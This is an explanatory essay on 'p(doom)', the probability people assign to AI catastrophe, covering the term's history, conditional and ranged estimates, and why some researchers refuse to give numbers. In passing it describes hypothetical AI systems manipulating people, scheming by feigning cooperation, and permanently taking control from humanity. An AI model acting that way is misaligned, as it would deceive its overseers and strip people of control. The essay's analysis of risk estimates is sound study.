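# Ranges, refusals and verbal answers to the question of how likely AI catastrophe is

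## What is being asked when someone asks for a p(doom)?

P(doom) is the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of either humanity's control over its future or that future's value. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, ask one another for this figure, and podcast hosts and reporters ask them for it in public.

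Answers vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios, lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said any guess would be a wild one and that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of this variation is real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the question doesn't specify what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions.

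### Where the term came from

The earliest recorded use of "p(doom)" was by a sceptic and referred to the end of the world in general. Tim Tyler, a programmer, wrote it in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI risk. He argued that people had predicted the end for thousands of years, and that the Doomsday Clock had stood at about five minutes to midnight for more than fifty years. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that they wanted attention. In 2010 he used the term again, in capitals, against the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which raised money to work on the dangers of AI.

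The next clear use of "p(doom)" comes from MIRI's own conversations. On 6 November 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed disaster scenarios with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a written chat published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). Yudkowsky described an AI system that starts trying to manipulate people while its makers are still debating whether to let it trade stocks. Shah replied that he could see how this led to existential catastrophe if the early warning sign did not worry the programmers, and added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". A crux is a point on which a disagreement turns. Shah did not define p(doom) there, and Yudkowsky did not ask him to. It is unknown whether Shah got the phrase from Tyler or colleagues, or came up with it himself.

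Newspapers began to explain p(doom) in 2023, describing it as an in-joke among AI researchers that had turned serious. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google the same year with a warning about the technology. The term reached a mass public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10 percent "within the next decade". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream". He quoted Hinton, who had told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. Harford asked what a sensible estimate would even look like.

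### A probability for something that can happen only once

Suppose a house buyer asks her solicitor how likely the sale is to go through by the end of June, and the solicitor says 80 percent. The sale is a single event that will either happen by then or not, and the 80 percent describes how strongly the solicitor believes that it will. Philosophers call this a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

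A choice between two bets gives the number a meaning. The solicitor must choose whether to win a prize if the sale completes or if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. She would choose the bag if 95 of the balls were red, and the sale if only 50 were. If she has no preference when 80 are red, her credence that the sale will complete is 80 percent.

A frequency, by contrast, comes from counting repeated cases. If 850 of the last 1,000 sales to reach this stage went through, the solicitor can start from 85 percent and come down a little because this seller sounds nervous. Her clients can also check later whether about 80 percent of the sales to which she gave an 80 percent chance went through. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

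Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has neither aid. We have no record of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, or of how they fared. People do use other records, such as how often species die out, or single cases, such as what happened to the Neanderthals after modern humans arrived. But they have to judge how closely any of these resembles AI, and that judgement is itself a credence.

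Forecasts of human extinction also can't be scored in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on forecasting Harford describes, made vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Even if everyone is alive in September 2036, a person who said 1 percent and a person who said 10 percent will both have seen what they expected, and the evidence will favour the first by only 0.99 to 0.90.

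Tetlock is now part of a project that partly avoids this difficulty. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters give probabilities for AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The small disasters can be observed, so a forecaster's record on them might be evidence of how well it predicts large ones. How strong that evidence is depends on whether small AI disasters and total ones have the same causes, a question on which nobody has a track record.

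### Event, period and condition

Someone who asks for a p(doom) usually hasn't specified what counts as doom or by what date. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) listed four things the term can refer to: AI killing us within five to ten years, AI killing us within 80 to 200 years, our dying shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), or our dying shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly everything). He guessed that there were about ten more.

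An invented speaker, Marta, shows how much this matters. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that somebody will build superintelligence within ten years, 80 percent within a century and 90 percent ever. If somebody does, she puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent, of AI takeover at 30 percent and of losing most of the future's value at 40 percent. By takeover she means that AI systems permanently take control from humanity, whether or not anyone survives. She counts every takeover as a loss of most of the future's value, along with some futures in which a few people use AI to rule badly for ever.

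These last three figures are conditional probabilities: the probability of an event given that something else is the case. To get from them to an answer with no "if" in it, Marta multiplies. For takeover within a century the sum is

p(takeover) = p(superintelligence) × p(takeover | superintelligence) = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24,

where the upright bar reads "given". (Strictly she should add the chance of takeover without superintelligence. She puts that at zero, and she assumes that any catastrophe follows at once.) Doing this for each case gives her twelve answers.

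| Event | Given superintelligence | Within ten years | Within a century | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| AI takeover | 30% | 12% | 24% | 27% |
| Loss of most future value | 40% | 16% | 32% | 36% |

Marta can truthfully tell one interviewer 4 percent and the next one 40 without having changed her mind about anything.

People differ on which event p(doom) refers to. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Under the extinction definition, someone who expected AI to kill 99.999 percent of humanity and keep the remaining eighty thousand or so people alive for study could give an answer near zero. The technical term "existential catastrophe"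 can also mislead, because its usual definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

A commenter on King's post wrote a short dialogue about the result. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will probably lose power. Bob, who takes doom to mean that everyone dies, says his is 5 percent and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes Bob thinks humanity is unlikely to lose power, but he puts the chance at 95 percent and accepts it for the sake of progress. They seem to disagree about how likely this outcome is, though their estimates are close, and they never discuss whether it would be acceptable, which is where they differ.

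Press coverage can misstate the period even when the speaker has given one. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Shendruk quoted the words correctly but a few lines later gave them as "by 2030", and a summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) had "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would come to about 1 percent a year and a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. To reach 10 percent by then, the yearly risk would have to be more than twice as high. People who expect AI systems to grow more capable usually put more of the danger in the later years, which makes the share before 2030 smaller still. The forecasts that Harford reports also vary with the period, putting the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. King notes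 that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

Conditions are the easiest part to miss, because people rarely state them when they answer. Someone who gives an unqualified 10 percent may be sure that superintelligence is coming and think it will probably turn out well, or may give superintelligence a one in ten chance and think it would certainly be fatal. The first person would want to hear about ways to make such a system safe, and the second about whether present methods can produce one.

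An estimate also depends on what governments and companies do. Suppose Marta's 30 percent for takeover averages two cases she thinks equally likely: 50 percent if companies build superintelligence with present methods, and 10 percent if they build it under strict international control. If someone asks her how likely takeover is if nothing changes, she should say 50 percent. A reader of Hanania made the same point in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* about other people's low figures, some of which surely include an expectation that governments will step in. Anyone who cites such a figure as a reason for governments to stay out is rejecting one of the assumptions that keep it low.

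Two smaller ambiguities remain. Some people count nuclear war or engineered pandemics in their p(doom), as King acknowledges. Doing so would make a large difference for the forecasters in Harford's column, who put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent. People also differ on whether to adjust their estimates for the opinions of others. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 percent to account for other experts' views.

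### Four kinds of answer

After settling on an event, a period and a condition, a person still has to choose how to express the answer. A point estimate is a single number. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave one when he put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss, according to the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A range is a lower and an upper number from one person, such as Amodei's 10 to 25 percent or the 10 to 90 percent that the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave in 2023.

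Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" doesn't exactly fit either definition. Neither does the "at least ten percent" given by Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher interviewed in the same series as Irving. Both gave a minimum but no maximum, so recording either answer as "10 percent" mistakes a minimum for an estimate.

A refusal is an explicit decision not to give a number when asked for one. Someone can doubt the numbers and still give one. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and Scribner lists Hinton's own figure, 10 to 20 percent, directly above that remark. King avoids the term "p(doom)" altogether because he finds it vague and objects to it as rhetoric, but he would still discuss the chance of a precisely described event with a listener who understands probability.

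The last kind is the verbal hedge, a word or phrase such as "non-zero", "non-negligible" or "likely" used in place of a number. Scribner used "non-zero" when describing the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, although Hubinger had given a figure. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is also a verbal hedge, because he ranks AI catastrophe below nuclear war but leaves the listener to decide how likely nuclear war is.

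The spread of answers across a group can look just like a range given by one person. AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI researchers, asked in December 2024 about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and published the results in September 2026. According to Hanania, a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 percent or less, and three quarters answered 25 percent or less. Smartmania reports that the mean was 18 percent. It was well above the median of 10 percent because a minority of very high answers pulled it up. The question received 1,489 replies, and only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey.

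"Between 1 and 25 percent" fairly describes the middle half of those replies, but it doesn't show how sure any of the researchers was. The quartiles would be the same if all 1,489 had been completely confident in their own figures. If they had all wavered between 1 and 25 percent and then written down 10, the survey would have shown complete agreement.

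## What does an answer such as "10 to 90 percent" mean?

Someone who gives a range is sometimes reporting how unsure they are, but people can arrive at the same two numbers from at least five different positions.

Someone who answers "10 to 90 percent" may have only a rough opinion so far and expect that, after a month of studying the arguments, her estimate would fall somewhere in that range. She may have a firm opinion of her own and mean that she considers estimates below 10 or above 90 percent overconfident. She may think that no single number describes what she believes. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probabilities. She may have a definite answer for each of several definitions or conditions, as Marta did in her table, where the answers ranged from 4 to 40 percent. Or her answer may change from day to day, from 10 percent on a good day to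 90 percent on a bad one.

A listener can't tell from the numbers alone which of these she means. But the people whose ranges are repeated most often gave at least a little explanation, and their explanations differ much more than their ranges do.

### What five people said

Shane Legg gave the earliest of these answers in 2011, a year after he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, in a written interview on LessWrong. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints the exchange in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The interviewer asked what probability Legg gave to human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". For the year after something like human-level AI arrives, Legg wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

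Legg blamed the evidence, which was poor for everybody, so another month of thought probably would not have helped him much. His answer therefore seems closer to an imprecise credence than to an unfinished estimate, although he never denied having a best guess. The question was also ambiguous. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will do AI badly, and a 50 percent chance of extinction if they do, could answer 50 percent or 5 percent, depending on whether she took "badly done" as given. Legg's reply does not suggest that he was making this distinction.

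Holden Karnofsky's range of 10 to 90 percent describes which estimates he finds reasonable in other people. In August 2022 Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* The essay, which he calls a nearcast, asks what would happen if world-changing AI arrived soon, in a world much like the present one. On whether AI would take over in that scenario, he wrote, "I don't currently have much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" either way, and he defined highly confident as under 10 percent or over 90.

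Karnofsky's own estimate could have been anywhere between those limits, because he gave only the range of estimates he considered reasonable, and only for takeover in one scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave both his own estimate and the point below which he considered other estimates unreasonable when he wrote about doom in 2023. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying that doom was 70 percent likely and that people who put it below about 20 percent were "being very unreasonable".

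Jan Leike agreed to a range that someone else had put into words. In August 2023, when he was co-leading a new OpenAI team that aimed to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years, he appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked for his p(doom). Leike said he didn't find the question very useful, because his number would reflect his "current mood" more than any fact about the world. He also said that people could still greatly influence how AI turned out, and that an accurate figure would have to account for a very large number of scenarios.

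Wiblin then gave his own guess of more than 10 percent and less than 90. He said he hadn't spent much time narrowing it down, and that the exact figure within that range didn't seem likely to affect his day-to-day decisions much. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

Wiblin was describing a rough opinion that he saw little need to refine. Leike had just been talking about his moods and how much depends on what people do. They agreed on the numbers but may have meant different things by them.

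The magazine Fast Company also printed Leike's range, almost certainly on 7 December 2023, so its source could have been the podcast episode, which came out on 7 August. Reference sites such as Sizzltek date the article to 12 July, which would mean that Leike had already given the range somewhere else. But Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023), a summary of the same article, dates it to 7 December. Americans write that date as 12/07, which a European would read as 12 July. The article also includes Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, a figure he gave in a podcast interview that October.

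An estimate that shifts with mood is different from one that changes for a reason. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Nobody would record that as "20 to 80 percent", since he had dropped the lower number. If Leike's answer moves with his mood, he hasn't dropped either end of his range.

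Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, was chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. That June he had discussed AI risk with the podcast host Logan Bartlett. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a repost of an article from the technology site Futurism, reports that he put the "probability of doom" between 5 and 50 percent. 404 Media's *Emmett Shear* gives the same range. Both paraphrase him, so his exact wording is unclear. BGR's *OpenAI’s new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) reports that he shared part of the conversation on X and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs".

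Shear explained his ranges more fully in December 2023 in *If AI were up to Emmett Shear*, an interview published by the financial technology company Mercury. He said he didn't believe in point estimates for probabilities. He compared a belief to a commodity on an exchange, which has a bid-ask spread rather than a single price. The spread is the gap between the most that buyers offer and the least that sellers accept.

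Suppose the solicitor from the house sale can buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if the sale completes by the end of June. If her credence is exactly 80 percent, she should be willing to buy the ticket for anything less than £80 and sell it for anything more. If her credence is imprecise, with a spread of 60 to 90 percent, she will buy below £60 and sell above £90, but at £75 she will do neither.

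But Shear gave a different reason when the interviewer asked him for the probability that, once self-improving AI had passed a certain threshold, we would be stuck on a path to misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours). "That depends a lot on how we get there," he said, and gave a range of "1 to 50%". Someone can have a precise credence for each way of getting there and still need a range to cover them all. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, for instance, describes constantly thinking about separate risks for worlds in which AI systems scheme (pretend to cooperate while pursuing other aims) and worlds in which they don't. Shear's remark about paths supports reading his range as a set of conditional answers, while his remark about commodities supports reading it as an imprecise credence, and he may well have meant both.

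His lower bound fell from 5 percent in June, when he was talking about doom in general, to 1 percent in December, when he was talking about being stuck with misaligned AI after a threshold. The fall therefore isn't good evidence that he had become more hopeful.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, said in October 2026 that his p(doom) was 5 to 50 percent, "depending on the definition of doom". He was counting "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. On his blog in March 2023, he had given about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Because extinction is a much narrower event, the two answers are compatible, and they don't show whether he became more worried between 2023 and 2026.

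A range based on definitions is easy to improve, because the speaker can say which number goes with which definition. In 2023, for example, Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46 percent. "Between 20 and 46 percent" would also have been accurate, but readers would not have known that most of the gap came from futures in which most people live.

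### From a range to a single credence

Leike told Wiblin that to get an accurate probability "you need to integrate over this large space" of scenarios. The calculation is short once someone has decided how likely each scenario is.

Suppose a woman thinks that the chance of catastrophe, p, depends on facts she doesn't know, such as how hard it is to give a superintelligent system the goals its makers intend. She spreads her belief over the possible values of p and puts a weight f(p) on each, so that the weights add up to 1. Her credence that the catastrophe will happen is the mean:

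P(catastrophe) = ∫ p f(p) dp.

If she spreads the weight equally from 0.1 to 0.9, then f(p) is 1/0.8, or 1.25, everywhere in between, and the integral comes to 1.25 × (0.9² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.5. Now suppose a colleague thinks the problem is either fairly easy or nearly hopeless. He puts a weight of 0.7 on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and 0.3 on a 90 percent chance, and his credence is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

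Another colleague who reversed those weights would get 0.66. All three can truthfully say "10 to 90 percent", even though one thinks catastrophe is nearly twice as likely as another does. With more lopsided weights, the credence could be almost 10 percent or almost 90 percent.

A listener who takes the midpoint of a range assumes that the weights on the low and high values balance. Manifold's *P(Doom)*, a prediction market on the next figure Shear would state in public, has this assumption in its rules. A range of 15 percentage points or less counts as its midpoint, so "10 to 25 percent" would count as 17.5 percent. A wider range doesn't count at all.

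The cut-off is sensible, because the midpoint can be badly off when a range is wide and starts near zero. If someone answers "5 to 50 percent" and gives every percentage point equal weight, their credence is the midpoint, 27.5 percent. But many people think about small probabilities in multiples, and would put as much weight on 5 to 10 percent as on 10 to 20 or 20 to 40. Their credence is then 0.45/ln(10), or 19.5 percent. For Shear's range of 1 to 50 percent, the two methods give 25.5 and 12.5 percent.

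The midpoint would probably misrepresent Leike as well. Later in the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of his team's chances that "it's pretty likely going to work, actually". He meant the technical problem, and he went on to list other ways AI could go wrong, including misuse, a less careful developer, and competition between companies that leaves ordinary people behind. Still, someone that confident in his main project could easily put the chance of catastrophe well below 50 percent and give the same range.

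Some people object to reducing a spread to its mean. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition on the future of AI, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argued that means mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He preferred to show the whole spread, and said the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

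The colleague with a credence of 34 percent thinks it more likely than not that the risk is only 10 percent, which a listener who hears "34" couldn't tell. But if he has to decide today whether to let a company go ahead, 34 percent is the right figure to use, because it includes the possibility that the problem is nearly hopeless. That possibility is the less likely one, but it contributes 27 of the 34 points. The spread helps in deciding how much to spend on finding out whether the problem is nearly hopeless before anyone goes ahead.

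Whether a listener can work out a speaker's current probability from her range depends on what she meant by it. The listener can do so if the range covers the opinions she might hold after a month of study, because her probability today should be the average of those opinions, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives a 0.7 chance to ending the month at 10 percent and a 0.3 chance to ending it at 90 percent, she should already be at 34 percent. If she were at 20 percent now, she would expect her estimate to rise on average, so she should raise it before the month begins.

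If the range covers different conditions, the overall credence is the average of the estimates for each condition, weighted by how probable that condition is. Suppose Shear's 1 percent applied to a careful path and his 50 percent to a reckless one, and he gave the reckless path a 40 percent chance. His overall credence would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 20.6 percent.

A range that covers different definitions has no meaningful average. If Aaronson's 5 percent is for extinction and his 50 percent is for any disaster that people bring on themselves with AI's help, both figures can be correct, but their average, 27.5 percent, is not the probability of either event. Averaging Karnofsky's limits doesn't give his credence either, because they don't show where between them it lies. A person with an imprecise credence will say that she has no f(p). Philosophers of probability disagree about whether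 she is entitled to say so.

### Fifty percent as an expression of uncertainty

People who are very unsure can also answer with a single number. Geoffrey Irving answered 50 percent in October 2026, for the case in which somebody builds superintelligence, and presented the number as reflecting his own uncertainty.

He had described that uncertainty in June, when Reed (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Irving thought that the AI companies' plans for keeping superintelligence under control could work, but he knew of no strong argument that they would. The companies' evidence all comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when systems become better than the people supervising them. He is wary of assuming that good behaviour will carry over, partly because of an experience at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained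 a model to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered the questions without racism, but it would write horrible racist poems.

Irving's 50 percent differs from the 50 percent people give for a fair coin because it comes from having no convincing argument in either direction. We know a lot about coins, so that 50 percent stays the same however many times somebody tosses one. The difference doesn't matter for a single bet, but it matters a great deal for how much new evidence changes the estimate.

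Imagine two people who both say 50 percent. Anna is certain that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 50 percent. Ben thinks that it is either 10 or 90 percent, depending on whether present methods for controlling AI are any good, and he gives the two possibilities equal weight. They now learn that another civilisation used the same methods to build superintelligence and survived. Anna stays at 50, because she regards the two cases as separate tosses of a coin. Ben reasons that survival was nine times as likely if the lower figure is right, so his weight on that figure rises from 0.5 to 0.9. His new credence is

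0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

One piece of evidence has taken him from 50 percent to 18. If the other civilisation had died, he would have gone to 82.

Irving seems closer to Ben. He told Reed that his new research organisation, Resolution, wants to use mathematics and small experiments to study problems that arise only above human level. A result showing that one family of methods works there and another fails should change his estimate a lot. His 50 percent and Leike's 10 to 90 percent could therefore describe the same beliefs, since Irving gave only a central estimate and Leike agreed only to a range.

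### Does a very wide range tell a listener anything?

The obvious objection to "10 to 90 percent" is that it covers four fifths of the scale. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is very different from a 90 percent chance, so someone who says it could be either has told a worried listener very little.

When discussing dates, Shear himself told Mercury that it is easy to be right if you say something will arrive between one day and 10,000 years from now, and that the hard part is narrowing the interval. His own 90 percent interval for the arrival of general AI was four to 40 years, and he wanted to know how people with narrower intervals could know so much about something nobody had built.

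*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one example, two people estimate how much the US government spent on education in 1987. One says $18 to $20 billion and the other says $20 to $40 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, so only the wider estimate was correct, but most participants preferred the narrow one.

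Yaniv and Foster proposed a simple formula for such preferences. An estimate gets a penalty of

|t − m|/g + α ln(g),

where t is the true value, m the middle of the interval, g its width, and α a measure of how much the listener dislikes width. The estimate with the smaller penalty wins. With α set to 1, the narrow estimate gets 3.5/2 + ln(2), or about 2.4, and the wide one gets 7.5/20 + ln(20), or about 3.4. The narrow estimate wins whenever α is above about 0.6. Listeners will forgive a miss if it is a near miss and the answer was specific.

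Shear's four to 40 years fits this formula because, if general AI arrives, its arrival date will be t. A range for p(doom) doesn't fit, because the catastrophe will either happen or not. Those outcomes count as 100 percent and zero, and neither lies between 10 and 90. Without a true value to put into the formula, only the penalty for width remains. If people judge p(doom) answers as they judged the education estimates, they will prefer "15 to 20 percent" to "10 to 90 percent", and no later event can show that the narrower answer was unjustified. A speaker who wants to sound knowledgeable therefore has a reason to narrow the range even if she has learned nothing.

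An answer of "10 to 90 percent" is vague, but it still rules out confidence on both sides, and plenty of people are confident. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was 10 percent, so anyone who says "more than 10 percent" about the same event disagrees with at least half of the researchers who replied. At the other end, the range excludes the estimates of Yudkowsky, whom Best of AI lists at above 95 percent, and Yampolskiy, whose figure is 99.99 percent.

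An answer such as "10 to 90 percent" works best when the range covers what the speaker believes, or what she thinks reasonable people can believe. It fails if the range comes from different definitions. Someone who says "5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition" may be entirely confident that humanity won't go extinct.

How useful the answer is also depends on what the listener has to decide. Wiblin said that above 10 percent it was "incredibly important" to work on lowering the probability, and that below 90 percent there was still hope of doing so. He was choosing what to work on, and any number in that range led him to the same choice.

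Other decisions depend on whether the probability is high enough to justify a precaution. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. A government that accepted this would shut the field down at either 10 or 90 percent, so it would not need a narrower range. But a government willing to stop AI development only if the risk was above 30 percent could not tell from "10 to 90 percent" whether to stop.

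## Why do some researchers refuse to give a number?

Neel Nanda runs the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, according to 80,000 Hours. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined to give one, saying that he was "not particularly confident" in his answer and that the custom of demanding quick guesses makes such numbers seem more important than they are. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post about people who dislike the term, quotes his reply.

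Low confidence is a weak reason for not giving a number, because a probability expresses how unsure someone is. Someone who can't choose between 5 and 40 percent can give both as a range. On another occasion, Nanda gave a partial answer, "at least ten percent", which only required him to be confident that lower figures were wrong.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes an argument about newspapers before the coronavirus pandemic. A journalist who put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10 percent could have made that the headline, since a one in ten chance of months indoors and a wrecked economy is news. Newspapers instead worried about alarmist posts on social media. The journalist could have written this headline without believing a pandemic was coming, but she needed some reason to choose 10 percent rather than 1 percent. Nanda may have meant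 that he has no such reason.

His complaint about off-the-cuff numbers is harder to answer, because it concerns how listeners respond to them. One LessWrong writer leaves numbers out of posts because, in that writer's experience, if a post includes one, about half the comments are about it. This is only an impression, but a plausible one. It is a better reason to decline in a quick interview than in a long one, where there is time to explain.

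### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done more than almost anyone to persuade people that AI might kill them, wishes people would stop using "p(doom)". He wrote on X that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading their "insane made-up" AI timelines (guesses about when general AI will arrive), and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom) instead.

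He gave five objections. Doom depends on what people do, so a useful probability has to be conditional on some action. People with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. Forcing rough intuitions into numbers may damage one's own thinking. Most people have never had the calibration training needed to give such a number meaningfully. Finally, he said that people actually use the number socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

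Yudkowsky has long had this worry about intuitions. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he advised against using "non-numerical procedures to create what appear to be numerical probabilities". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, from 2021, he wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about when AI would arrive into probabilities because he feared that the stated probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions.

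Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks readers to suppose that its two writers had predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to know how they got that figure before acting on it. Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of records on AI catastrophe makes a probability improper or only very uncertain.

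Yudkowsky called his own intuitions "pretty rough log-odds", and this helps to explain how a number could distort them. If the chance of an event is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that:

L = log₂(p/(1 − p)).

Every doubling of the odds adds 1 to L. At 50 percent L is 0, at 67 percent it is 1, and at 80 percent it is 2.

Suppose a researcher can judge the strength of the evidence only to within a band three units wide on a log-odds scale, where each unit doubles the odds of catastrophe. If her band runs from −1.5 to 1.5, it covers probabilities from 26 to 74 percent, and she seems to know very little. If it runs from 6 to 9, it covers 98.5 to 99.8 percent, and she seems to know a great deal, though she is equally unsure in log-odds. The chance of survival is about eight times as high at one end of the second band as at the other.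 If she answers "99 percent", her listeners will think her estimate is more precise than it is.

But she could avoid this by giving the whole band, and log-odds are themselves numbers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread wrote that he had often seen Yudkowsky make this claim but had never read a longer defence of it. The commenter thought that numbers make beliefs clearer and let people check them against one another. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of AI takeover by 2040 and a 30 percent chance by 2100 has made a mistake, which would have been hidden if they had said "quite likely" and "a serious possibility" instead.

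Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing a p(doom) to an average. Two people who tell each other their average is 7 will probably assume they agree, even if one averaged 6 and 8 and the other 1 and 13. When two data scientists get the same answer, they have usually used similar models, so the match is good evidence that they agree. People who estimate the risk from AI don't share a model, so a match between their numbers is much weaker evidence of agreement.

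The objection about training doesn't explain why Yudkowsky avoids giving a number, since he has written about calibration for years. It is also unclear how much training would improve forecasts of extinction, since nobody can score them afterwards. The objection applies equally to words, because an untrained person who says "unlikely" is relying on the same judgement.

### The number as a badge

The "astrological sign" objection is about how people treat each other once they know each other's numbers. A reader of the thread complained that people with a high p(doom) often tell others to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa.

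Isaac King made this complaint at greater length in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, published on LessWrong on 2 January 2024. He wrote that people worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses their term, while their opponents call them "doomers" and dismiss the whole group as soon as one member makes a bad argument. He recalled a Twitter joke that anyone whose p(doom) was too low would be turned away from the "cuddle pile" of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good by calculation and takes a strong interest in AI risk.

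King also thinks probabilities are bad for persuasion. He says most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so they reject both at once. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation turns into an argument about what probability is. King would rather tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". He suggests getting people used to numbers on harmless subjects first, such as by telling a friend there is a 60 percent chance you will come to the party tonight. He points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without relying on specific probabilities, which they mostly left to academics.

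King labelled *Stop talking about p(doom)* "Complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. One reply found a real weakness in the post. If someone says only that AI is risky, an opponent can answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without saying how likely the disaster is. King agreed that probability would then be relevant, but thought it better for the opponent to have raised it. The same reader argued that the belief that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is far easier to mock than the term "p(doom)", in which case dropping the number wouldn't prevent much ridicule.

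### Near-certainty without a number

A researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects when others ask how sure he is. This seems odd given the book's title and his p(doom), which Best of AI lists as above 95 percent.

A reader of his thread similarly thought that p(doom) had predictably grown out of the discussion that followed "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky described humanity's chances in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that he had written about "fighting for changes in log-odds" and had never stated an absolute figure.

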